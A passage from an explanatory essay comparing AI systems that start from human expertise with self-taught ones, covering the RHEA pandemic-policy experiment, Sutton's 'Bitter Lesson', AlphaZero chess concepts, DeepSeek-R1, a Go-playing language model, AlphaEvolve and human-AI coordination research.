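Meyerson and colleagues consider the empirical preference the most important measure and conclude that decision-makers would probably adopt RHEA's policies. But they inferred these preferences from how strict governments were at the start date, without asking any decision-makers. This assumes that a government cares only about the total cost and the number of cases. Limiting gatherings to ten people adds 4 points to the cost, while closing all but essential workplaces adds 3, though many governments would surely find the second measure harder to accept. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that using a prescriptor in a particular place would first require working out realistic costs for that place.

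### What the evolved schedules looked like

The best expert schedules formed a fairly continuous series from lenient to strict. RHEA filled in and extended this series, while evolution from scratch produced scattered schedules that had less in common. Meyerson and colleagues compared the schedules on five properties.

Focus is higher when a schedule uses fewer of the 12 interventions. Unlike most governments, the experts concentrated on a few interventions, and RHEA kept this approach. Using fewer interventions could make a policy easier to explain to the public.

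Swing is the difference in strictness between a schedule's strictest and least strict days, and separability measures how clearly the schedule divides into a strict phase and a lenient one. The experts tried larger values of both than governments used. RHEA mostly returned to values like those of real policies, though it sometimes kept very high separability.

Agility counts how often the most frequently changed intervention switches level, and periodicity measures how much of this switching follows a weekly cycle. RHEA's policies scored higher on both measures than those of the experts and most real governments. Weekly cycles are possible, since Portugal and France used them for a time, but *Neuroevolution of Behavior* acknowledges that they tend to be harder to carry out.

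The same chapter reports that evolution from scratch also produced frequent changes and weekly cycles. In 2020, Miikkulainen and colleagues had already evolved a prescriptor from random weights that alternated weekly between opening workplaces and partly closing them. So RHEA seems to have taken its focus from the experts, while the cycles came from the search.

Miikkulainen and colleagues interpret the alternation as a hint that schools or workplaces should open on fewer days. Their networks could not output recommendations for remote work on some days or better ventilation, so switching was the only way to express a partial measure. The cost scale may also encourage switching. Alternating between levels 1 and 2 costs 1.5 on average, which no fixed level does, and the scale adds no cost for the switching, although it might burden parents who have to rearrange their work every other week.

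### Who deserves the credit

Because RHEA records the parents of every network, it can trace each final policy back to the experts' prescriptors. A child gets half of its ancestry from each parent, so if a child of copies X and Z is crossed with X, the grandchild is 75% X and 25% Z. Averaging these shares over the final Pareto front gives each expert's contribution. Some final policies came from a single crossover between two copies, while others had long and complicated family trees.

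The competition used a version of this calculation as one measure of a submission's quality, averaging the shares over the whole population and all generations. In Cognizant's results, the leading team supplied 21% of the ancestry and the top four together 59%, while eight of the 22 teams supplied less than 1% each. The random networks in the starting population contributed almost nothing. The ranking was quite stable between runs, and the leading team's share typically varied by only two or three percentage points.

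Teams with better prescriptors generally contributed more, but some weak submissions contributed a surprising amount. A prescriptor that does badly overall can still contain something useful, such as a good rule for when to tighten restrictions, and crossover can pass that on to a better network. In one case, RHEA found a good schedule between submitted schedules that were not themselves on the experts' front. Meyerson and colleagues conclude that a wide variety of expertise is worth collecting, even if some of it has no obvious use.

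That may be right, but ancestry doesn't measure usefulness. Crossover picks weights at random, so a child could be half descended from a weak prescriptor but perform well only because of the other parent. The program also gave every team a similar chance to reproduce at the start, so some of a weak team's weights could have spread without helping. Removing a weak submission and running evolution again would show how much it mattered. Meyerson and colleagues don't report such a test, although a run took only about nine hours on one 16-core machine. If prizes or payment are to depend on ancestry share, this test seems necessary.

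### The same predictor as guide and judge

Meyerson and colleagues used the same predictor to select networks during evolution and to measure the final results. With 200 networks and 100 generations, each run considered about 20,000 candidates. Some score well because they are good policies, and others because the predictor overestimates them. Selection favors both kinds, so a longer search can find more policies that score well only because of the predictor's errors.

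The reported scores also appear to come from the same 90 days and 20 places used to evolve the networks. The experts had to write programs for 235 places and for dates they did not know in advance, while evolution could adapt the networks to these specific days and places. The experts could use Cognizant's example predictor during development, so some may have tuned their programs to it too, but the evolved networks still had a considerable advantage.

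Meyerson and colleagues used Cognizant's standard predictor throughout, although the first phase of the competition had produced dozens of others that could have provided a better check. XPRIZE's rules describe a plan to combine the best ones into a stronger predictor for judging the second phase. The result would be much more convincing if RHEA's policies had also beaten the experts' policies according to predictors that weren't used in the evolution.

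This problem affects the comparison with the experts more than the comparison with evolution from scratch, which used the same predictor and had as many attempts to exploit it. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the experts' solutions helped the search, but much weaker evidence that the resulting policies would have been better than the experts' in real life.

Meyerson and colleagues claimed in an award presentation that RHEA "dominates the union of all submissions", but they measured it against neural copies of the experts' programs, not the programs themselves. For both cases and cost, the copies' ranking had a correlation of about 0.7 with the originals' ranking. Meyerson and colleagues consider this a success, since many prescriptors had similar scores and could easily change places. But a correlation between rankings can't show whether the copies were as good as the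 originals. If every copy led to 20% more cases than its original, the rankings by cases would still match perfectly.

The copies may have lost some of the original programs' abilities. They saw only the number of cases per 100,000 residents over the previous 21 days, while some of the original programs used other data and specialised in particular places. The copies also learned only from recommendations in which every intervention had the same weight. The competition had asked teams to handle different costs, so the copies could not learn any skill the original programs had at this.

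### Would evolution from scratch have caught up?

RHEA and evolution from scratch both stopped after 100 generations. By then, the experts' solutions had given RHEA a better start and a better result. Testing the second part of the textbook's claim, about better final solutions, requires a longer comparison. A run took about nine hours, so evolution from scratch could have continued for ten times as many generations in less than four days. The published results don't show whether it would have levelled off well short of RHEA or overtaken it, as AlphaGo Zero overtook the network that had learned from human games.

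Comparing the methods at equal generations also leaves out the experts' work. XPRIZE states that competing teams contributed more than 1.99 million hours of research and development. The rules limited the competition to 200 teams, so each team would have done about 10,000 hours of work, or five years of full-time work for one person, within a few months, which is hard to believe. But even 1% of the total would be about 20,000 hours of skilled work, compared with nine hours on one computer. Ignoring this work is reasonable when the solutions already exist, but if someone has to organise a competition to get them, it could be the largest part of the project's effort.

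Meyerson and colleagues also estimate that one run of RHEA used 3.9 million joules of energy (about 1.1 kilowatt-hours), while training AlphaGo used 880 billion joules, more than 200,000 times as much. The AlphaGo figure is really an estimate for AlphaGo Zero, assuming 6,380 of Google's TPU chips ran at 40 watts each for 40 days.

The two numbers measure different kinds of work. AlphaGo Zero had to learn Go from scratch, while RHEA started with 169 finished solutions. RHEA's figure covers only one of ten runs and excludes training the copies, training the predictor and all the teams' computing. Scoring a pandemic policy with a small predictor also takes far less computation than playing millions of games with tree search. To judge the value of human expertise, RHEA should be compared with evolution from scratch on the same task. Evolution from scratch used the same population size and number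 of generations, so it presumably needed about the same amount of energy.

### Use in the real world

From May 2020 to December 2022, the Cognizant team retrained its predictors and prescriptors every day. The predictor's greatest success came in March 2021, when it forecast a huge wave in India while cases there were still low. Its data already included the delta variant's spread in other countries. *Neuroevolution of Behavior* says that India could have avoided much of the wave by following the prescriptors' recommendations, but this is also a model prediction.

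The predictor did much worse with the omicron variant, which spread around the world so quickly that there were no earlier outbreaks to learn from. By 2022, people also responded differently to restrictions, and vaccination, testing and masks had changed what the restrictions could achieve. The team found that training on less data worked better, as long as the data was recent. RHEA's policies evolved against a predictor from early 2021, so their high scores are weak evidence of how they would have performed a year later. The experts' prescriptors date from the same period, so starting from them would not have solved the problem.

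Governments used some of the related work. *Neuroevolution of Behavior* reports that the pandemic system helped inform Iceland's decisions on opening schools in autumn 2021. XPRIZE reports that one of the two winning teams, from Valencia in Spain, worked directly with its regional government. In these cases, officials used predictions or experts' own programs, not policies that RHEA had evolved from those programs.

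Meyerson and colleagues say that nobody had yet tested RHEA's prescriptors with users. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence that the policies are safer, or that officials would accept them more readily because they started from human solutions. The weekly cycles are slight evidence against easier acceptance, since they are among the least familiar parts of the schedules.

Cognizant announced that RHEA won a gold award at the 2025 Humies, a competition for evolutionary methods that match or exceed human results. But little practical use seems to have followed. Cognizant's *Bridging human expertise and AI to tackle global challenges* (2025) mentions climate policy and resource allocation as possible uses but reports no deployment. Project Resilience, led by the United Nations agency ITU, aims to build a platform where experts can contribute solutions to such problems.

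The most developed later application is a system for planning land use to reduce carbon emissions. It also evolves policies against a surrogate model, but its networks start from random weights rather than experts' plans. It made large changes in the few places where they mattered most, and so did better than two simple rules for converting land to forest.

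## Does human knowledge limit how good a system can become?

The pandemic experiment ended too early to test whether human expertise leads to better final solutions. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, expects the opposite in the long run. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back on 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in several fields. Building researchers' own knowledge into a program always helps at first, but later the program stops improving, and the knowledge may even hold it back. The breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning, two general methods that keep benefiting from more computation.

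Sutton's reason is mostly economic. The price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount, in which case human knowledge is one of the few ways to make a program better. A search can use extra computation to look further ahead, and a learner can use it to practise more, but a list of expert rules gains very little from it. Researchers could in principle pursue both approaches, but each takes time away from the other, and hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

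KataGo's Go-specific features and training targets cut the computation it needed by a factor of about 2.6. If the price of computation halves every two years, waiting a little under three years would save as much money without them, but the features would still help someone who needs the program this year.

Sutton's examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

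Sutton's examples are good evidence against building human ways of thinking into a program, but much weaker evidence against giving it examples of what people do. This is a narrower conclusion than people often draw from his essay. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) note in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that early chess engines were based on human knowledge, and that their superhuman strength came from adding enormous computing power to it. The winning methods in speech and vision learned from large collections of recordings and images, many of which people had labelled.

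### From built-in rules to human data

Six years later, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton applied a similar argument to human data in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They attribute the recent progress of large language models to training on huge amounts of human-generated data, then fine-tuning on experts' examples and preferences. They predict that the next generation of agents will become superhuman by learning "predominantly from experience". The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* presents the essay as a successor to "The Bitter Lesson".

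Behavioural cloning doesn't train a system to do better than the people it copies, and it has no solution to copy when nobody has solved the problem. But a system that learns "predominantly" from experience can still start by learning from people, and the first AlphaGo imitated people before it surpassed them.

Silver left Google DeepMind and started a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest ever seed investment, at a valuation of $5 billion. The company aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls it an "anti-LLM" developer, meaning that it rejects the usual approach of using large language models. Three of the researchers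 who joined in 2026 had worked on AlphaStar, which depended heavily on human games. The company appears to have published no results by late 2026, so the investment shows only that investors find the idea plausible.

Sutton has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they want agents to learn continuously from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it has learned. If they are right, the world's complexity is a problem for self-taught systems too. AlphaZero had an exact simulator, but an agent without one has to gather experience at the speed of real events.

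### Chess ideas that were missing from human games

If human knowledge limits a system, a self-taught program should learn some things that people don't know. Schut and colleagues looked for such ideas in AlphaZero's chess network and then tried to teach them to people.

Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, given by a vector v. For each concept, they find the v with the smallest ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, that satisfies constraints tying it to the concept. Minimising this sum pushes most entries to zero, so v keeps only the features that matter for the concept. They also use the tree search, because many chess ideas are plans that become visible only over several moves.

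This produces many candidate concepts, and two filters remove most of the uninteresting ones. To pass the first, a concept has to contain information that appears in the network's representation of AlphaZero's games but not in its representation of human games. The human games covered a wider range of positions, so concepts did not pass simply because AlphaZero's games were more varied. The second filter tests whether a concept can be taught. Another AI agent that doesn't know the concept studies examples of it, and Schut and colleagues keep the concept if the examples help the agent with a related task.

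The researchers then turned the remaining concepts into puzzles for four top grandmasters, including former world champions. In one position, most players would use a rook to capture a pawn on the side of the board where the fight is. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's moves in example positions, all four grandmasters got better at finding the moves it would choose.

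Only four players took part, and agreeing with AlphaZero in selected puzzles doesn't show that they would win more games. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Still, the players' comments suggested that they understood the plans, even though the ideas were new to some of the best players in the world.

The study shows that a self-taught program found ideas that human games lacked, but not that a program trained on human games first would have missed them. Schut and colleagues' own example of machine knowledge, move 37 in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, astonished Lee and the commentators, yet it came from a version of AlphaGo that had started by imitating people. To find out whether starting from human games limits what a program learns, someone would have to train AlphaZero with and without them, using the same network and search, and compare the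 concepts in the two finished programs.

### When a human start wears off

Human knowledge can serve as a starting point, which affects what a learner does first, or as a permanent constraint, which affects what it can do or be rewarded for, however long it trains. The two are easy to confuse because both make a learner behave like a person early on.

Suppose a policy has a choice between two moves. Move A earns 0.5 on average and move B earns 1, but people nearly always play A, so a clone plays it 99% of the time. Many reinforcement learning methods keep a score for each move and raise or lower it after each attempt. In one common method, the average change in a move's score is proportional to

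π(a) [r(a) − r̄]

Here π(a) is the probability of the move, r(a) is its reward, and r̄ is the policy's average reward. For move B this is 0.01 × (1 − 0.505), or about 0.005. If the policy had started by choosing at random, it would be 0.5 × (1 − 0.75), or 0.125, which is about 25 times as large. The clone learns slowly because it rarely tries the better move. It does eventually learn to prefer move B, and with this method the time it takes is roughly proportional to 1/π(B). Starting at 0.1% instead of 1% would take about ten times as long.

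Now add a KL penalty that lasts throughout training. Language model developers usually use the version Σ π(a) log [π(a)/π_H(a)], in which the current policy π and the human policy π_H have swapped places compared with the AlphaStar formula. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best possible policy is

π*(a) = π_H(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 0.1, the best policy plays move B 60% of the time. With β at 1, it plays B only 1.6% of the time. More practice can't improve on this, because the policy is already optimal for the objective it has. If people never play a move at all, its probability stays at zero for any positive β.

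Other permanent constraints include a fixed set of input features, a network that can't represent a better strategy, and a reward for agreeing with an expert. Whiteson's hand-designed network, which learned quickly and then levelled off, was probably this kind of constraint.

Even when human knowledge is only a starting point, a learner can stick to it indefinitely if nothing makes it try alternatives. AlphaStar's designers worried about this with flying units, which lose games until an agent learns to use them. Starting from random play doesn't reliably prevent the problem, since a learner can also settle on a poor strategy of its own.

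Search can help a learner get past the limits of human play, but human bias can affect the search too. Suppose a network trained to copy human moves gives an unusual move a probability of 0.001, and the program already has another move with an average value of 0.3. In the AlphaGo Zero formula, with the exploration constant k set to 1, an untried move gets a bonus of 0.001 × √N after N visits. If the unusual move's estimated value starts at zero, the search won't try it until N reaches about 90,000. AlphaGo Zero ran only 1,600 simulations per move. Adding random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search, as AlphaZero does, gives such moves a better chance of being tried.

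The effect of starting from human knowledge depends on how much practice is available, how often the learner explores, and whether the intermediate steps towards a better strategy also improve results.

### Language models with and without worked examples

Language models begin with far more human knowledge than any Go program because they are first trained to predict text that people wrote. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested how much additional human help these models need before reinforcement learning. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models that started from the same text-trained model.

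The first, R1-Zero, went straight to reinforcement learning. It attempted problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, and software rewarded it for correct answers and for using the required format. It had no worked solutions to imitate at this stage. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages.

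DeepSeek first trained R1 on a few thousand readable worked solutions and then used reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME and wrote much clearer answers than R1-Zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 71.5%, slightly below R1-Zero's 73.3%. R1 also went through later training stages, including one on a much larger set of examples, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the first few thousand solutions.

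DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language and reported that this made the model perform slightly worse. The constraint is permanent, but many users would gladly accept the small loss in performance for reasoning they can follow.

Neither model learned from scratch. A network with random weights, choosing among 100,000 word pieces, would produce one particular ten-piece answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward. R1-Zero's model got 15.6% of the contest problems right before reinforcement learning began because it had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics. The "Zero" in its name refers to the missing worked examples.

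### Teaching a language model to play Go

General reasoning skill doesn't carry over to every task. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,000 Go positions, on which R1 chose an acceptable move only 17.6% of the time. They also trained a language model called LoGos to do better.

Ma and colleagues took ten million positions from more than five million games by professionals and top amateurs. For each position, they had KataGo list its ten best moves, along with likely continuations and the chance of winning. A template turned each list into a short explanation that identified the player to move, went through several candidate moves, and named the best one. The team trained the model on these explanations, 100,000 pieces of Go commentary, and long worked solutions from fields such as mathematics and programming.

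In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote a group of answers for each position, and a program scored them against KataGo's list. KataGo's first choice scored close to 1, lower choices scored less, and a move outside the top ten scored 0.1. Training then reinforced the answers that scored above their group's average.

With this method, the first stage might matter because when every answer in a group misses the top ten, they all earn the same reward, and the rewards don't show which was better. One ordinary language model in the study, with 32 billion weights, found a top-ten move 6.8% of the time before any Go training. At that rate, all eight answers in a group of eight independent answers would miss 57% of the time. LoGos found a top-ten move roughly 65% of the time after its first stage, and at that rate all eight would miss in about one in 4,400 groups.

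Ma and colleagues tested the first stage by removing or changing it.

| Model | Share of positions with an acceptable move |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best other general model tested | 34.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without the first stage | Below 67.4% |
| First stage with moves but no explanations, then reinforcement learning | Below 50% |
| First stage with explanations, before reinforcement learning | 60–70% |
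| Both stages (LoGos, larger version) | 88.6% |
| A network that imitates human beginners | 67.4% |
| A network that imitates professionals and top amateurs | 87.8% |

The explanations made a large difference. A model first trained only to name the next move ended far behind one trained to compare candidate moves, even though both then went through reinforcement learning. Models that had already learned to copy R1's reasoning ended up lower than those that started as ordinary language models, so skill at long reasoning did not make up for a lack of Go knowledge.

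In one of these experiments, going through the Go data twice instead of once in the first stage gave the model a higher score at the start of reinforcement learning but a lower score at the end. Perhaps the second pass left the model with less variety to explore, though Ma and colleagues don't establish the cause. Sutton would expect this result, but it comes from one comparison with one type of model.

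These results need some caution because the test accepts any of KataGo's top ten moves, so even a network that imitates beginners gets 67.4%. The runs also lasted only about 1,000 to 1,500 updates, so the low scores without a first stage may be partly due to short training. Most of the expertise didn't come from people. Human players supplied the positions and the commentary, but KataGo, which had learned from random play, chose the recommended moves and determined the rewards. The experiment is good evidence that a learner benefits from the knowledge of a largely self-taught expert.

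KataGo's judgement also permanently constrains LoGos. If LoGos found a brilliant move that KataGo had left out of its top ten, it would receive a reward of 0.1, the same as for a blunder. To surpass KataGo, LoGos would need a different reward, such as one for winning games.

LoGos had learned to choose good moves and to write like a Go commentator, but its commentary often didn't explain the move. Strong amateurs checked 226 of its answers and approved the move in 218. Of the explanations for those 218 moves, they judged 121 correct, 60 ambiguous and 37 wrong.

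A simpler human choice also limited the model. Ma and colleagues first described each position as a list of all the moves so far, and accuracy fell as games got longer. They then added a grid showing where each stone was, which largely solved the problem.

### Expert hints and simple seeds in evolved programs

In the evolutionary methods described so far, mutation made random changes to a network's weights. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, instead evolves computer code and uses a language model to propose the changes. It picks a promising program from its collection, prompts the model for an edit, runs the new version, and stores it with its score. Human knowledge can enter through the first program, the instructions to the model, and what the model learned from human text and code.

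In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In most cases it matched the best known solutions, and in several it improved on them. They found that expert advice in the instructions almost always led to better results. The system tended to make the most of the advice while keeping its basic idea. This evidence is mainly the experience of skilled users, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a hint can improve the final result as well as speed up the search. It also suggests a risk that the system could keep the basic idea of bad advice.

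Some researchers deliberately start with a weak program. In its capture-the-flag experiments, *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) starts every run from a simple strategy in which two attackers head straight for the enemy flag and one defender stays near home. The strategy has no evasion or coordination, to leave room for improvement. The language model is instructed sometimes to make small changes to constants and sometimes to write a completely different algorithm. Writing a different algorithm lets the search abandon its first solution in a single step, which random changes to a network's weights could hardly do.

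*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a bare program, in this case to avoid steering the search towards human designs. The researchers wanted a tree search that would work in many games without adjustment. All five of their runs began with a plain version of the formula that AlphaGo Zero uses to choose which move to explore. This version had a fixed exploration constant of 2 and no special rule for estimating the value of untried moves.

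The runs produced different improvements. One multiplied the exploration constant by 1 + 0.05 ln|A|, where |A| is the number of available moves. The multiplier is 1.15 with 20 moves and 1.29 with 361, so the search explores a little more widely when there are more options. Another run gave later simulations, which usually follow better moves, more weight than early ones when the search averages its results.

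Li and colleagues compared the evolved searches with 15 established methods whose settings they had tuned. The evolved searches ranked above the standard formula in 65% of the 50 games used for evolution, 62% of 19 other games, and 70% of 360 games that software had built from written rules. The evolved searches and the standard formula performed about equally when both used the same trained neural networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions. One run tested around 6,400 programs and used about $5,400 of language model output, which is much less than years of research would cost.

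The seed was simple compared with a good game program, but it already contained the standard search formula, and the language model's training data presumably described many refinements of it. The instructions also required the model to handle untried moves explicitly and suggested adapting exploration to the properties of each game. Li and colleagues argue that the model didn't simply recall existing methods, because the exact formulas and their combinations were new. That seems fair, but combining familiar ideas in new ways is still very different from learning without human knowledge.

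Even when people start with a simple seed and leave out their own assumptions, evolution can evidently add unhelpful ones. Li and colleagues took one evolved search and removed each of its four main additions in turn. On the 360 new games, each removal raised its win rate against the established methods by about 5 to 6 percentage points. They suggest that some of the additions suited the fixed number of simulations used during evolution but not the time limit used in the test.

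Neither study ran the same search from a strong seed, so neither can show that starting from a weak one leads to a better final program. A fair test would start several runs from the bare program and several from the best published one, give both groups the same language model and budget, and continue until both stopped improving. It would also have to vary the instructions, because the seed might hardly matter if the model is told to rewrite everything. The closest evidence is from older evolutionary methods, where Friedrich and Wagner found that seeding helped in some cases and hurt in others.

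Li and colleagues also tested their programs against specialised game engines. Even against the engines' easiest settings, the evolved programs scored at most 7% in chess and 10% in Go on a small board, but 32% to 41% in Othello. Li and colleagues conclude that a general search can make better use of a program's knowledge for judging positions, but can't make up for missing knowledge. As AlphaZero showed, that knowledge doesn't have to come from people.

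## Can self-taught agents work with people?

AlphaZero was able to become superhuman at chess without any information about how people play because people were only ever its opponents. A program that has people as partners, or needs some of them as allies, has to act in ways that fit what they do, and it may never learn how people behave by practising against copies of itself.

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Let u(π, σ) be the average result for a player who uses policy π against an opponent who uses policy σ. The best result the player can guarantee is

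v = max over π of min over σ of u(π, σ)

A policy that achieves this is an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time, which breaks even on average against anyone. If self-play converges in such a game, it converges to an equilibrium. Two training runs may find different equilibrium strategies, but this does no harm because each guarantees v.

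*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to show why a program that expects good play can fail with a human partner. In the competitive game, the program chooses a branch worth at least 3, so its human opponent's mistakes can only help, and it gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, the program chooses a branch worth 8 if its human partner replies well. The partner replies badly, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

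The agents that won at Dota 2 played in teams, but their teammates came from the same training, so they had all learned the same habits.

### Which side of the road?

Suppose two drivers approach each other on an empty road, and each keeps to their left or their right. Both score 1 if they make the same choice and 0 if they crash. Both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, because a driver who switched alone would cause a crash. Both keeping right is another, for the same reason. A convention is the equilibrium a group uses, and the problem of reaching the correct one is called equilibrium selection.

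Self-play settles on keeping left or keeping right by accident. If the current policy keeps left with probability p, keeping left earns p on average and keeping right earns 1 − p. At p = 0.51, left is slightly better, so training raises p, which makes left better still, until the agent always keeps left. An agent that starts at p = 0.49 ends up always keeping right.

An agent that learned to keep left and one that learned to keep right each get a perfect score when paired with a copy of themselves. But where people drive on the right, the agent that keeps left scores 0 with every human driver, and its training results give no warning of this. More self-play can't help, because the agent's policy is already optimal in self-play.

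Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained groups of ten agents to drive around a grid. An agent earned 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, and agents scored worse when they were moved to a group with the other convention.

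Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed this with only 20 recorded actions, two from each driver in the group that a new agent was going to join. They rewarded the agent during self-play for matching these actions, which was enough to get it to drive on the correct side. An agent that only cloned the 20 actions could not drive. The successful agent learned to drive through self-play and needed the recordings only to learn which side the group used.

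Many tasks have far more than two possible conventions. In another of their experiments, a speaker chose from 20 meaningless symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to visit. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and partners who had trained separately could not communicate.

Some conventions also earn more than others. In a hunting game, an agent earned 1 point for reaching a plant, while two agents who reached a stag together earned 5 each. Agents trained by self-play ended up going for plants in every run, because hunting is worthwhile only if the partner hunts too. Agents given a moderate number of recordings of hunters often learned to hunt, and earned more than two self-taught agents playing together. The recorded hunters were specially trained agents, not people.

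An agent can sometimes find a shared convention without observing anyone. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two strangers who each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same one, both get its payoff, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two agents that trained separately match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Other-play trains the agent with a partner for whom the nine identical levers are randomly shuffled. The tenth lever is then the only reliable choice, and it earns 0.9.

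Hu and colleagues also tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Self-taught Hanabi agents can develop private codes, such as using a hint about red or yellow cards to mean that the partner's newest card is playable. When paired with separately trained partners, other-play agents scored higher than self-play agents. They also scored higher in preliminary tests with people.

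But other-play needs something that makes one option stand out. On the empty road, left and right are mirror images, so after shuffling, every policy earns 0.5. An agent has to observe people to learn which side they drive on. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, also showed that other-play can have several best solutions that are incompatible with each other.

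### Cooking with a self-taught partner

Mixed teams of people and self-taught agents had done well in Dota 2, but Carroll and colleagues suspected that this was due to the agents' individual skill. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in which coordination matters more. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a dish. Each soup they serve earns both cooks 20 points. Some of the five kitchens are so cramped that the cooks easily block each other, and in one, neither cook can make soup alone.

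Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen. They used half of the recordings to train a model that imitates a human partner, and trained an agent by reinforcement learning to work with this model. They used the other half to train a second imitation model for testing.

Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves. With the test clone, their scores fell so far that they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. Part of the drop was unavoidable because the clone was a weaker cook than a trained agent. That doesn't explain all of it, since the agent that had practised with the first clone did much better.

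Sixty people then played online, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than the self-taught agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. In some kitchens, it and its human partner outscored pairs of people.

The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the self-taught agents' habits. Carroll and colleagues had also excluded 41 games that were incomplete or in which the participant wasn't cooperating. When they included these games, the advantage over ordinary self-play narrowly missed statistical significance.

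The self-taught agents' mistakes seemed to come from following conventions that people didn't share. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only the top one and stood waiting beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they had learned to walk in one direction and kept bumping into people walking the other way.

The clone behaved more randomly than a self-taught partner, so it may instead have helped just by putting the agent in a wider range of situations, whether or not it resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because agents trained in a group had the same problems as those trained by plain self-play, but each group contained only three agents.

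### Training with varied partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind tested the idea with a much larger group in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), using a new method called Fictitious Co-Play. First, 32 agents learn by self-play from different random weights, so they can settle on different conventions. The software saves a copy of each one before training, when it is about half as good as it will become, and when training ends. A new agent then trains with all 96 copies as partners. The copies no longer change, so the new agent has to do all the adapting.

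In a study with 114 people, teams delivered significantly more soup with this agent than with a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together, or an agent trained with a human clone. People also preferred it to all three, though the preference over the clone-trained agent was only just significant.

The agent needed to train with unskilled partners as well as skilled ones. In simulated tests, the agent and a model trained to imitate human play delivered 10.6 soups per game on average, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained only with fully trained partners. When the agent was tested with an untrained partner, the same restriction on its training reduced the average from 8.6 to 1.0. People often stand still, which skilled self-taught agents rarely do, so an agent that has practised only with skilled partners has little experience of working around someone who is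 standing still.

This result shows that human data isn't always necessary, but it doesn't show that varied partners are better than good human data. The clone-trained agent practised with a single clone, based on half of five recorded games per kitchen, while the other agent practised with 96 partners. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining variety with human-like play. They also used simulated tests, including tests with a human clone, to help choose which agents to try with people, so human data played a part in selecting agents, though not in training them.

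How well the method works depends on the number of possible conventions. If there are two, such as driving on the left or the right, the chance that 32 independent partners all learn the same one is about 1 in 2 billion. If there are 6,840, as in the symbol game, 32 partners cover less than half a percent of them. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that more complex games might need an unrealistically large group of partners.

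### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Every unit is equally strong, so attacks often need a second unit's support, and a support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the game's design forces players to form alliances, since nobody can win without help. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to work out each other's intentions from the moves.

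Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021). They first tested it on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which keeps the map and the huge number of possible moves but removes the need for allies. Over 26 games against top players of this version, DORA won 87% of the points, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck.

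They then trained DORA from scratch on the seven-player game and tested it against other programs. One was SearchBot, which uses human games and looks one turn ahead. Another started self-play from networks trained on human games and kept using the human-trained network to suggest moves during training. In each test, one program played against six copies of another, so a program as good as its opponents would average 14.3% of the points.

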